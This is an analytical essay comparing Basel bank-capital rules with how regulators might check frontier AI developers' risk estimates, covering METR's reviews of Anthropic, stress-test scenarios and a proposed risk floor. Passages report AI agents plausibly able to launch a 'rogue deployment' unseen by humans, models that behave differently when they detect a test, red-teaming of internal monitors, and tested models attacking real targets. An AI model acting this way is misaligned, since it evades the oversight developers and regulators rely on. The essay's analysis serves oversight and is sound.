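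Backtesting would not settle whether a bank's model is right. If the model is right and losses exceed the bank's figure only once every 1,000 years, the bank has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without such a loss. If the model is too optimistic and losses exceed the figure once every 100 years, the chance is still 90%. Backtesting an AI developer's estimate of a very rare catastrophe would have the same problem.

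A longer loss history does not always help a bank predict legal losses, because they depend on what prosecutors and courts decide years later. In August 2014 Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle US claims that largely concerned mortgage securities. Countrywide and Merrill Lynch had sold many of those securities before Bank of America bought the two companies, so it could hardly have predicted the settlement from its own earlier loss records.

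### The formula that replaced the models

The Basel Committee abolished the approach in December 2017 because, it said, the financial crisis had shown that some banks held too little capital for their operational losses and that losses from misconduct and weak controls were very hard to model. In an earlier consultation it had also complained that banks' methods were complex and varied so widely that nobody could compare the results.

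The replacement starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size built from its interest, fee and trading income and averaged over three years. The basic charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A multiplier then adjusts the charge for the bank's own losses:

Capital = basic charge × ln( e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss ÷ basic charge)^0.8 )

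The average annual loss covers the past ten years. If the bank in the example has a business indicator of €2 billion, its basic charge is €120 million + €150 million = €270 million. With average losses of €18 million a year, the multiplier is 1 and the requirement stays at €270 million. If average losses are €25 million a year, the requirement rises to €298 million. The two curves, which differed by a factor of four, now change the requirement by about a tenth.

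The formula gives steadier results than the models, but not more accurate ones. If the Pareto-type curve is correct, €298 million is little more than a quarter of what the old 1-in-1,000 standard would require. The Committee in effect gave up on measuring the extreme loss and settled for an amount that outsiders can check.

Banks complain that the formula measures how much business they do rather than how well they run it. The loss multiplier partly addresses this, but national authorities may fix it at 1, as the EU and the UK have done. Two banks with the same income then need the same capital, even if one has far better controls. Fixing the multiplier does have the advantage of removing a bank's incentive to record fewer losses to lower its capital requirement.

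Banks that rely on fees also objected to an earlier US version of the formula, proposed in 2023. It counted the larger of a bank's gross fee income and gross fee expense, so a business with a thin margin could attract a large capital charge. Critics also said the proposal did not account for the overlap with the Federal Reserve's stress test, which already projects operational losses.

### Borrowers who almost never default

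Large companies and banks default so seldom that their lenders have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a bank has lent to 100 large companies for six years and none has defaulted. The chance of such a record is 74% if the true probability of default (PD) is 0.05% a year, and 5% if it is 0.5%. A 5% chance is not low enough to rule out the higher PD, especially if the six years included no recession. In the Basel formula, a PD of 0.05% gives a risk weight of about 17% and a PD of 0.5% gives about 62%, so the same clean record can support capital requirements that differ by a factor of about three and a half.

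Loss given default (LGD) is even harder to estimate, because only borrowers that default provide data on it. Even at a PD of 0.5%, a lender would expect three defaults in those six years, and three recoveries are little help in predicting the next one.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to end internal models for loans to banks and to the very largest companies. The final standard of 2017 is softer and still allows models for loans to banks and large companies, but only in the foundation version, in which the lender estimates the probability of default but not the loss given default. It does not allow models for shareholdings.

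It is sensible to draw the line between default probabilities (PDs) and recoveries, although a bank's PD for a large company is not very reliable. A supervisor can at least compare it with other banks' PDs for the same company, agency ratings and bond prices. Recovery estimates are much harder to compare because recoveries depend on each loan's collateral and terms.

### The US proposal of March 2026

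The Federal Reserve and the other two US bank regulators would withdraw far more. On 19 March 2026 they proposed a new calculation for the nine largest and most international US banks. It would replace credit models with rulebook weights and operational risk models with a formula, but keep models for market risk. The law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the regulators' estimates for the nine banks, in billions of dollars of risk-weighted assets (RWA).

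| Risk | Current model-based rules | Proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4,890 | 6,165 | +26% |
| Operational | 1,745 | 927 | −47% |
| Market | 453 | 546 | +21% |
| Worsening credit of derivatives partners | 280 | 207 | −26% |
| Total after deductions | 7,362 | 7,820 | +6% |

In the credit row, models give lower figures than the rulebook, as is usually expected. In the operational row, however, US banks' models produced nearly twice as much RWA as the new formula would, probably in part because their loss records were full of mortgage settlements. Taking a model away can therefore benefit a bank by lowering its RWA.

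The actual effect is smaller than the table suggests, because the Collins amendment already holds these banks to the standardized total when it is higher. That total is $7,673 billion for the nine banks together, and the proposal would raise it by 2%. The new formula adds a charge for operational risk, which the current standardized total lacks. With planned changes to the stress test and to the surcharge on the largest banks included, the CET1 these banks need for operational risk would rise from $113 billion to $130 billion.

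The US formula would drop the loss multiplier and rely on business volume alone. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the formula would also count fees net of expenses and give a 70% discount on net income from investment management and similar services. Both changes address complaints from fee-based banks. The discount would also create room for disputes over how income is classified, since a bank would benefit from having more of it counted as investment management.

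Banks' own judgment would also still affect credit risk requirements. A loan to a company would get a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's internal rating system classed the borrower as investment grade. The 2023 version reserved this lower weight for companies with publicly traded securities, but the new one extends it to private companies, whose ratings are harder for outsiders to check. The regulators would require someone independent to validate the rating system every year and compare its ratings with outside information. But as with the EU's relief for unrated companies, a bank would benefit substantially from giving a borrower a slightly better rating at the threshold, since this would cut its RWA by 35 for each 100 lent.

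### Why market risk is different

A trading desk produces a gain or loss every day, so its model faces about 250 tests a year. Under the proposal, each desk would have to qualify separately by passing backtesting and a profit-and-loss attribution test, which compares the risk model's daily results with those from the system the traders use to value their positions. A desk that failed badly would go back to the standardized approach, and one with a milder attribution problem would face a surcharge. For the first three years, however, failing the attribution test would have neither consequence.

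Even on the trading desk, banks could not use their own models for the risk that a company whose bonds or shares they hold defaults. According to Simpson Thacher, the regulators turned down requests to allow this. The rest of the rules also separate price moves, which happen daily, from defaults, which are rare. Basel III also requires extra capital where a market risk depends on prices that are seldom observed. Barr, who voted against the proposal, objects that the US version would reduce this requirement.

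His larger objection is that the proposal leaves out the 72.5% output floor and caps the market risk figure at the standardized one. If a bank's standardized figure is 100 and its model gives 60, the bank uses 60. If the model gives 130, the bank uses 100. The cap therefore lets a bank benefit from its model in quiet years and ignore it whenever it gives the higher figure. One could defend the cap by arguing that a bank would otherwise give up a model that gave higher figures, but the bank would then lose the lower figures in quiet years too.

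The missing floor would matter less than the cap. Market risk is about 7% of the nine banks' proposed RWA, and nearly everything else would be calculated under standardized rules. A floor on the total, as in Basel III, therefore could not bind for the nine banks taken together even if their trading models produced a figure of zero. If a single bank's models halved its market risk figure, the floor would take effect only if market risk made up more than half of that bank's standardized total. A floor on market risk alone would have a real effect, but the Basel Committee agreed on a floor for the total. Barr has a stronger case when he warns that other countries will treat the US decision as a reason to drop the floor while keeping their credit models, since European banks already cite that decision.

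Barr counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements. However, the overall cut in capital requirements comes from changes to the surcharge and the stress test, not from ending credit and operational risk models. The regulators estimate that the large-bank proposal alone would raise CET1 requirements by 1.4%, and that these changes would turn the increase into a 4.8% cut. Barr would also keep the current standardized calculation alongside the new one, because two methods can catch different risks and because he thinks this ensures compliance with the Collins amendment.

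Once the rulebook sets the risk weights, a bank that wants a lower requirement has to argue about which category a loan belongs to, so banks' objections are often about definitions. Williams (2026), in *Banks have 'commitment' issues with the new Basel proposal*, reported that a proposed change to the meaning of "commitment" left banks unsure how to classify large parts of their lending. The regulators want the term to cover any agreed terms for future credit, even if the bank can cancel them at will. The largest banks would have to count 10% of such unused credit as if they had lent it. An unused $100 million credit line to a company with a 100% risk weight would then add $10 million of risk-weighted assets.

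The comment period closed on 18 June. The Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to the investor newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The final text may differ from the proposal, which did not set a starting date.

### Three conditions for letting a bank model a risk

Most of these decisions fit a single test, though no regulator has written it up as one. A bank may model a risk if it has enough data to estimate it, if outcomes can prove the estimate wrong within a few years, and if a supervisor can compare the result with other estimates of the same risk.

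| Risk | Enough data? | Checkable within a few years? | Comparable? | May banks model it under Basel III? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily trading losses | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, desk by desk |
| Home loans | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Default of large companies | Barely | Slowly | Yes, many share lenders | Yes, PD only |
| Default of governments | No | No | Yes, but banks disagree widely | Yes |
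| Extreme operational losses | No | No | No | No |

Loans to governments are an exception, as the Basel Committee left their treatment unchanged in 2017 even though there are few government defaults on which to base a model. Regulators have a conflict of interest, because they are appointed by governments and a stricter rule would make it more expensive for banks to lend to those governments.

The US proposal departs from the test in the other direction, because it would stop banks from modelling even home loans, which meet the conditions fairly well. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* page lists consistency among the aims, and using the same risk weights for every bank serves that aim regardless of how much data the banks have.

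A bank can meet the conditions and still report dishonest estimates, as happened with the German company loans. A supervisor still has to compare banks' figures with each other and check them against defaults.

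## AI developers' own risk figures and who re-estimates them

A bank with an approved internal model gives its supervisor a probability of default for each company it lends to. The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish hundreds of pages about the risks of those models, but they state most of their conclusions in words rather than numbers, so a regulator would often have no risk figure to check.

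### What developers report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the 186-page report on 14 August to cover the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, AI models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also gave "low" ratings to the risk from AI models automating AI research and the risk of them helping someone develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. It didn't rate hacking, although the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that hacking drove more of the changes in the report than any other subject.

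The misalignment rating rests on a formula much like the one for loan losses. As the AI writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it, each part of the risk is a product of three terms:

Expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these to mean a 5% chance and 40% of the harm remaining after mitigation, and another takes them to mean 0.1% and 20%. The first multiplies the harm by 2% and the second by 0.02%, so their estimates differ by a factor of 100 even though both accept the same wording. Nobody can backtest such a rating either, because no record of events would prove that "low" was wrong.

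No leading AI developer seems to publish a probability of catastrophe. The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a disaster.

The reports contain many numbers, mostly test scores. The table gives two sets of these numbers from the August report. Mowshowitz and 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) reproduce both sets. The index combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and has no plans to release it.

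| | Capability index | Success on Anthropic's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's human researchers | – | 85% |

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 rank in opposite order in the two columns, so which one is more capable depends on the test. Neither score measures risk, which also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work.

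Developers also report how much AI speeds up their staff. The forum user wunan quotes an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new AI model, in which heavy users estimated a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. These are self-reports, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

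The speed of AI progress is the figure closest in its effects to a bank's probability of default (PD), because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of that speed. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to the security blog post, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" as a precaution after several hacking incidents, while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The change had no set consequence, whereas reporting a doubling would have crossed a threshold in the company's own policy. The German banks likewise understated probabilities of default where those figures set their capital requirements.

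### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now ask developers to assess catastrophic risks, and none of them requires a number.

| | In force | Risk estimate | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | Required, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published summary of the developer's assessment | Developer must disclose any, but needs none |
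| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Not required |

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to requiring a risk figure, but developers can give either a percentage or a score such as "moderate". A developer that signs the Code must bring in independent evaluators unless the new AI model is as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

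California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This gives developers a common event to estimate, though they do not have to say how likely it is. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from AI models they use internally. New York is placing its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks.

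The AI Act goes further than the Code by letting the European Commission evaluate an AI model directly or appoint experts to do so, and demand access for that purpose. The Commission therefore has much of the legal power it would need for a supervisory test, but the Act sets no scenario, schedule or formula for one.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, which has no legal powers, has produced the closest thing so far to a supervisor's re-estimate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic was improving its AI models and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

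METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased AI models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

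In its main calculation, METR compared how fast scores on the capability index rose before and after October 2025, dating each AI model by when most of Anthropic's staff could use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

| Version of the calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
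| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AI models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each AI model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as big as one from 140 to 150 depends on that assumption, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

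Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the released AI models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Internal data on unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, but a regulator that waited for each public launch would have missed those models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Their subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

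In informal polls, staff said that the best internal AI model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole could still be working only twice as fast, because staff who set up an experiment in an hour may then wait days for a training run. But the poll result is a reason to be wary of using developers' survey figures as estimates of risk.

### What the public could not check

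METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect details that could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence affected, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. METR wrote that the redactions meant readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

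Anthropic's reason is plausible, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Still, the result is weaker than that of the 2009 bank stress test, where analysts could compare the supervisors' published loss rates with their own. Outsiders can question the slope of 1.9, but they cannot examine the evidence METR thought was better.

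METR also depends on the companies it assesses. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI models, mostly for data analysis. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. However, Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found one because they expected to.

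The terms also differ between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An earlier METR review shows why the risk from internal AI models is harder to assess. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' intentions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A model that Anthropic uses only internally, such as Model 2, cannot build up a record of safe public use.

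### Two versions of the same figure

METR made its own estimate and also reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated research in August. It had access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

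Describing 1.97 as "not yet 2" is defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July AI models was low. But it thought the report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

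On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers a speed-up that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future AI models. It did not say that current models had already produced the speed-up, so it did not fully accept METR's reading. The public record does not show whether METR's review caused the change. Companies also have a separate reason to be cautious in securities filings, because they can be liable for misleading investors.

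METR, an outsider with access to the private figures, found a gap within weeks. But it had that access because Anthropic offered it, and nothing obliged Anthropic to respond.

### Scenarios for an official test

In an official stress test for AI, a regulator could assume that a safeguard fails and ask what would follow, just as the Federal Reserve assumes a recession. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is one of the hardest problems in AI risk.

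One scenario would be the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic designs its protections against criminals and corporate spies, and says that neither it nor any other leading developer can reliably stop the most capable states. The regulator could assume that a state has stolen the weights, then test how long the developer takes to notice and what the model can do without the safeguards.

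A failure of safeguards is easy to imagine because Anthropic has had one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

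Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of those 133 million exchanges was a dangerous request, or 133 in all. A developer might assume that its filter misses 1% of them and that later review misses half of what gets through. If the two checks fail independently, fewer than one dangerous request gets past both on average. If the shared setting disables both checks, all 133 do. Bank capital formulas include a correlation because losses can occur together, and a common scenario would force every developer to say which of its safeguards can fail together.

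A scenario for skilled misuse would have to last for weeks. Anthropic argues that serious attackers spread their work over many requests, none of which looks harmful alone. Testing single requests would miss most of what these attackers do.

The results would have no common unit, unlike a bank's losses, which are all in dollars. A regulator could not add the hours until a developer notices a theft to a share of dangerous requests, so each scenario would need its own limit. The regulator would also have to decide beforehand what happens when a developer exceeds a limit.

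### Testing, data and staff

Governments already run some tests themselves, so not every figure comes from a developer. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several AI models, after removing their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten runs, or 8%, the models took action against real targets, including an attempt to slip malicious code into public software. Allowing for chance alone, the range is about 4% to 14%. The figure pools several models, so it is not the rate for any one of them.

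The episode also shows that testing can be dangerous, since a hacking agent tested on the open internet can harm strangers. The Federal Reserve's stress tests don't carry this risk, because simulating a recession cannot cause one. An official tester would need secure test environments as good as the developers' own.

Outsiders have tested safeguards too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI. Only one project has come close to the Federal Reserve's practice of examining every large bank together. That project, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), examined the most capable internal AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",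 in which agents run without human knowledge.

A regulator could collect data on standard forms like those banks fill in. Every developer would report its internal test scores, its computing use and the date when staff first used each AI model. Confidentiality would hinder a regulator less than it hindered METR, which could influence Anthropic only by publishing or by persuading it. A regulator can act on evidence that the public never sees, as bank supervisors do with data on individual loans.

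The speed of outside review matters more for AI developers than for banks. Anthropic's report described its position on 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 5 November. At twice the old pace of AI progress, those 16 weeks contained as much progress as more than seven months did before.

METR's effort took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, for one question at one company. As a rough estimate, a regulator covering four questions at five developers every quarter would need nearly 50 people for the analysis alone. That is a small staff for a financial supervisor, but recruiting them would be hard because the companies under review want to hire the same people.

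### When the estimates disagree

A regulator could impose its own figure, as the Federal Reserve does, or let the developer argue for a different one first, as the ECB does with banks. The ECB's rule would make better use of what developers know about their own systems, but it is slow. As a compromise, the regulator could apply its figure immediately and let the developer contest it afterwards, so that the developer does not benefit from delay.

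The rule must also specify how to handle uncertainty. Anthropic's threshold was a factor of 2, and METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3. If the rule uses the central estimate, the threshold is about as likely to be met as not. If a plausible chance of exceeding 2 is enough, Anthropic's private wording had already met the test in August. The two standards can give opposite answers from the same evidence, so a regulator would have to choose one before seeing the numbers.

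### How much of the test to keep secret

Just as banks can game a published stress-test model, AI developers can train their AI models on tasks like those in a published test, which raises the score without necessarily making the models safer. Unlike a loan in a Federal Reserve stress test, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. Mowshowitz argues that this distorts the results most when an AI model is dangerously misaligned, which is what the test is meant to detect.

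Hiding the tasks from the developer deals with the training problem but only partly with evaluation awareness, since an AI model might recognize an artificial situation it has never seen before. A regulator would also need to compare test behavior with records of ordinary use. Secrecy can also keep information out of the data that future AI models learn from, which is partly why Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report.

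Developers still need a way to contest a hidden test. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, partly because of the UK institute's results, it had not yet seen the transcripts. The institute may have been right, but a company facing a legal penalty could reasonably ask to check whether the tester had misread what happened.

Chance alone can also produce a wrong result. Suppose a hidden test has 100 dangerous tasks, and a developer fails if its AI model completes more than 10. A developer whose model completes 8% of such tasks on average would still fail about 18% of the time. If developers failed only when their model exceeded the limit on a second hidden set as well, that would fall to 3%. But a developer whose model has a true rate of 15% would then pass 19% of the time, compared with 10% with a single test.

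The regulator could publish the scenarios, the scoring rules and the limits, and keep only the tasks secret. After a disputed result, it could show the developer the transcripts, retire the tasks in them, and let independent experts who can see the remaining tasks decide whether the scoring was sound. Each appeal would use up some of the hidden tasks, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones. It would have to do this even without appeals, because AI models are improving so fast that many of the old tasks would become too easy.

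## Designing a floor for AI risk figures

No government appears to have set a floor for AI developers' risk figures, which is unsurprising because no law yet requires such figures. But researchers have proposed similar rules, and one of them takes the output floor directly from Basel III.

### What exists so far

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, makes the closest published proposal. It covers AI models that developers use internally and gives each one a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

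ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the AI model. A runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system in the industry. R does the same for the model's reach, which is how many users and other systems it could affect.

A developer that wants lighter rules has reason to choose low values for A and R, much as a bank prefers a low probability of default. Mehta would therefore write standard tables for both factors, "serving as an output floor". The tables would be clear enough that any trained evaluator would pick the same values. The developer would publish its own score next to the standard one, and outside auditors could check how it chose its values.

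In Mehta's worked example, an AI model has a C of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. Withholding information therefore puts the developer at a disadvantage, which is a good feature in any floor.

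The proposal does not specify how far a developer's score may fall below the standard one, so it has no counterpart to the 72.5% floor. ECAR also measures how much an AI model could affect, but not how likely it is to cause harm. And because A and R are measured relative to the rest of the industry, a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous, the score in the example halves and the model leaves the strictest tier. Mehta considers this suitable for tracking risk across the industry, but a floor needs a fixed benchmark.

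Other proposals are financial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes making developers insure against catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the catastrophe happens. Some people have also informally suggested that developers hold capital equal to a share of their revenue, with a larger share for riskier AI models. All of these require a risk figure, so they are possible uses for a floor rather than substitutes for one.

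### The formula and the ratio

A floor on probabilities could copy the Basel formula:

Counted risk = max(developer's figure, k × schedule's figure)

In an invented case, a developer estimates a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year that its AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, as California defines one, and the standard schedule gives 1 in 1,000. With k at 72.5%, the counted risk is about 1 in 1,380, and it would be the same if the developer had reported 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion. With k at 10%, the counted risk is 1 in 10,000.

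A 72.5% floor is workable for banks because their modelled and standardized figures are usually fairly close. In the Basel Committee's example, the modelled total was 54% of the standardized one, and the largest US banks' credit models give 79% of the proposed rulebook figure. Estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten or more, even between careful people with nothing to gain, so a 72.5% floor would treat nearly all of that disagreement as understatement.

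The right ratio depends on how wrong the schedule might be. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one figure in 20 more than ten times too high and one in 20 more than ten times too low. The last column shows how often the floor would then override a developer's estimate that was exactly right.

| k | Counted risk in the example | Chance of overriding an accurate estimate |
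|---|---|---|
| 72.5% | 1 in 1,380 | 41% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 31% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | Under 0.1% |

If the schedule were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 only that rarely, which is closer to the situation with bank loans, a 72.5% floor would override about 10% of accurate estimates.

If the schedule is right and the developer is wrong, a floor with k at 10% lets the developer count only a tenth of the true risk. The regulator should start with a low k, then raise it as the schedule improves.

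It could instead average the two figures on a logarithmic scale, which also gives 1 in 10,000 in the example. But an average always rewards a developer for lowering its estimate, honestly or not. If the developer cut its figure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the average would fall to about 1 in 32,000, while the 10% floor would stay at 1 in 10,000. Blum saw the same advantage in a crude minimum for banks, which limits what a bank can gain from a false report.

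Publishing both figures, as Mehta suggests, would take little work and could start before any floor applies. After a year or two, the regulator would know how far developers' figures usually fall below the schedule and which developers are unusual. The developer in the example would at least have to explain the 100-fold gap.

### Numbers without a loss record

Standardized risk weights for loans are based on decades of default data. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and the Basel Committee gave up modelling extreme operational losses for much the same reason. Mehta anticipates the objection that such a framework bases estimates on other estimates and could give false assurance.

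A regulator can still estimate a rare event by splitting it into steps that are easier to study. For a biological attack, the schedule might multiply three invented figures:

5 serious attempts a year × 1/50 chance that the AI model's help overcomes the main obstacle × 1/100 chance that the attempt then succeeds = 1 in 1,000 a year

Police and intelligence agencies know something about the number of attempts. Testers can study the second figure by comparing how far people get with and without the AI model. The third is mostly expert judgment. If the 90% range for each figure is a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the range for their product is about a factor of seven either way.

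Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of running a reactor. By 2011, five cores had at least partly melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, over about 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 2,900. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American designs. But three of the five cores melted because of a single tsunami. A calculation that multiplies the probabilities of separate failures can easily miss a common cause like this, and an AI schedule could have the same flaw.

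SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has published models of this general kind for cyberattacks that use AI. Experts supplied many of the numbers, and experts disagree a great deal. In a 2022 tournament organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. Those estimates are old and concern a more extreme event than a schedule would normally cover, but a regulator free to choose its experts could still probably move the schedule by close to a factor of ten. To limit this, the regulator could appoint the panel before seeing any developer's figure, publish each member's estimate and use the median.

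The schedule should change slowly while no catastrophe occurs. Suppose the regulator treats its figure of 1 in 1,000 as if it had already seen one catastrophe in 1,000 developer-years. Another 50 developer-years without a catastrophe would lower the figure only to 1 in 1,050, but one catastrophe in those 50 would raise it to 1 in 525. The regulator can also use near misses, which are more common, to correct individual steps, for example if testers find that an AI model helps novices much more than the regulator had assumed.

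All this leaves a lot of guesswork in the schedule. But the developer's own figure depends on the same guesses, and the developer benefits if they are low. A schedule at least applies one set of guesses to everyone and lets others see and criticize them.

### What the schedule should measure

The schedule has to assign each AI model to a risk class using features that an outsider can check. Those features should also be hard for a developer to change without making the model safer. Training compute is easy to define, and laws already use it. California's SB 53, for example, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic used less compute than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A schedule based on raw compute would put some of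 the most capable AI models in a low risk class.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well an AI model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm, also called loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026).

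Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

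On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer answered with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches an AI model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which Faisal reproduces, shows how much this omission matters. Its capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

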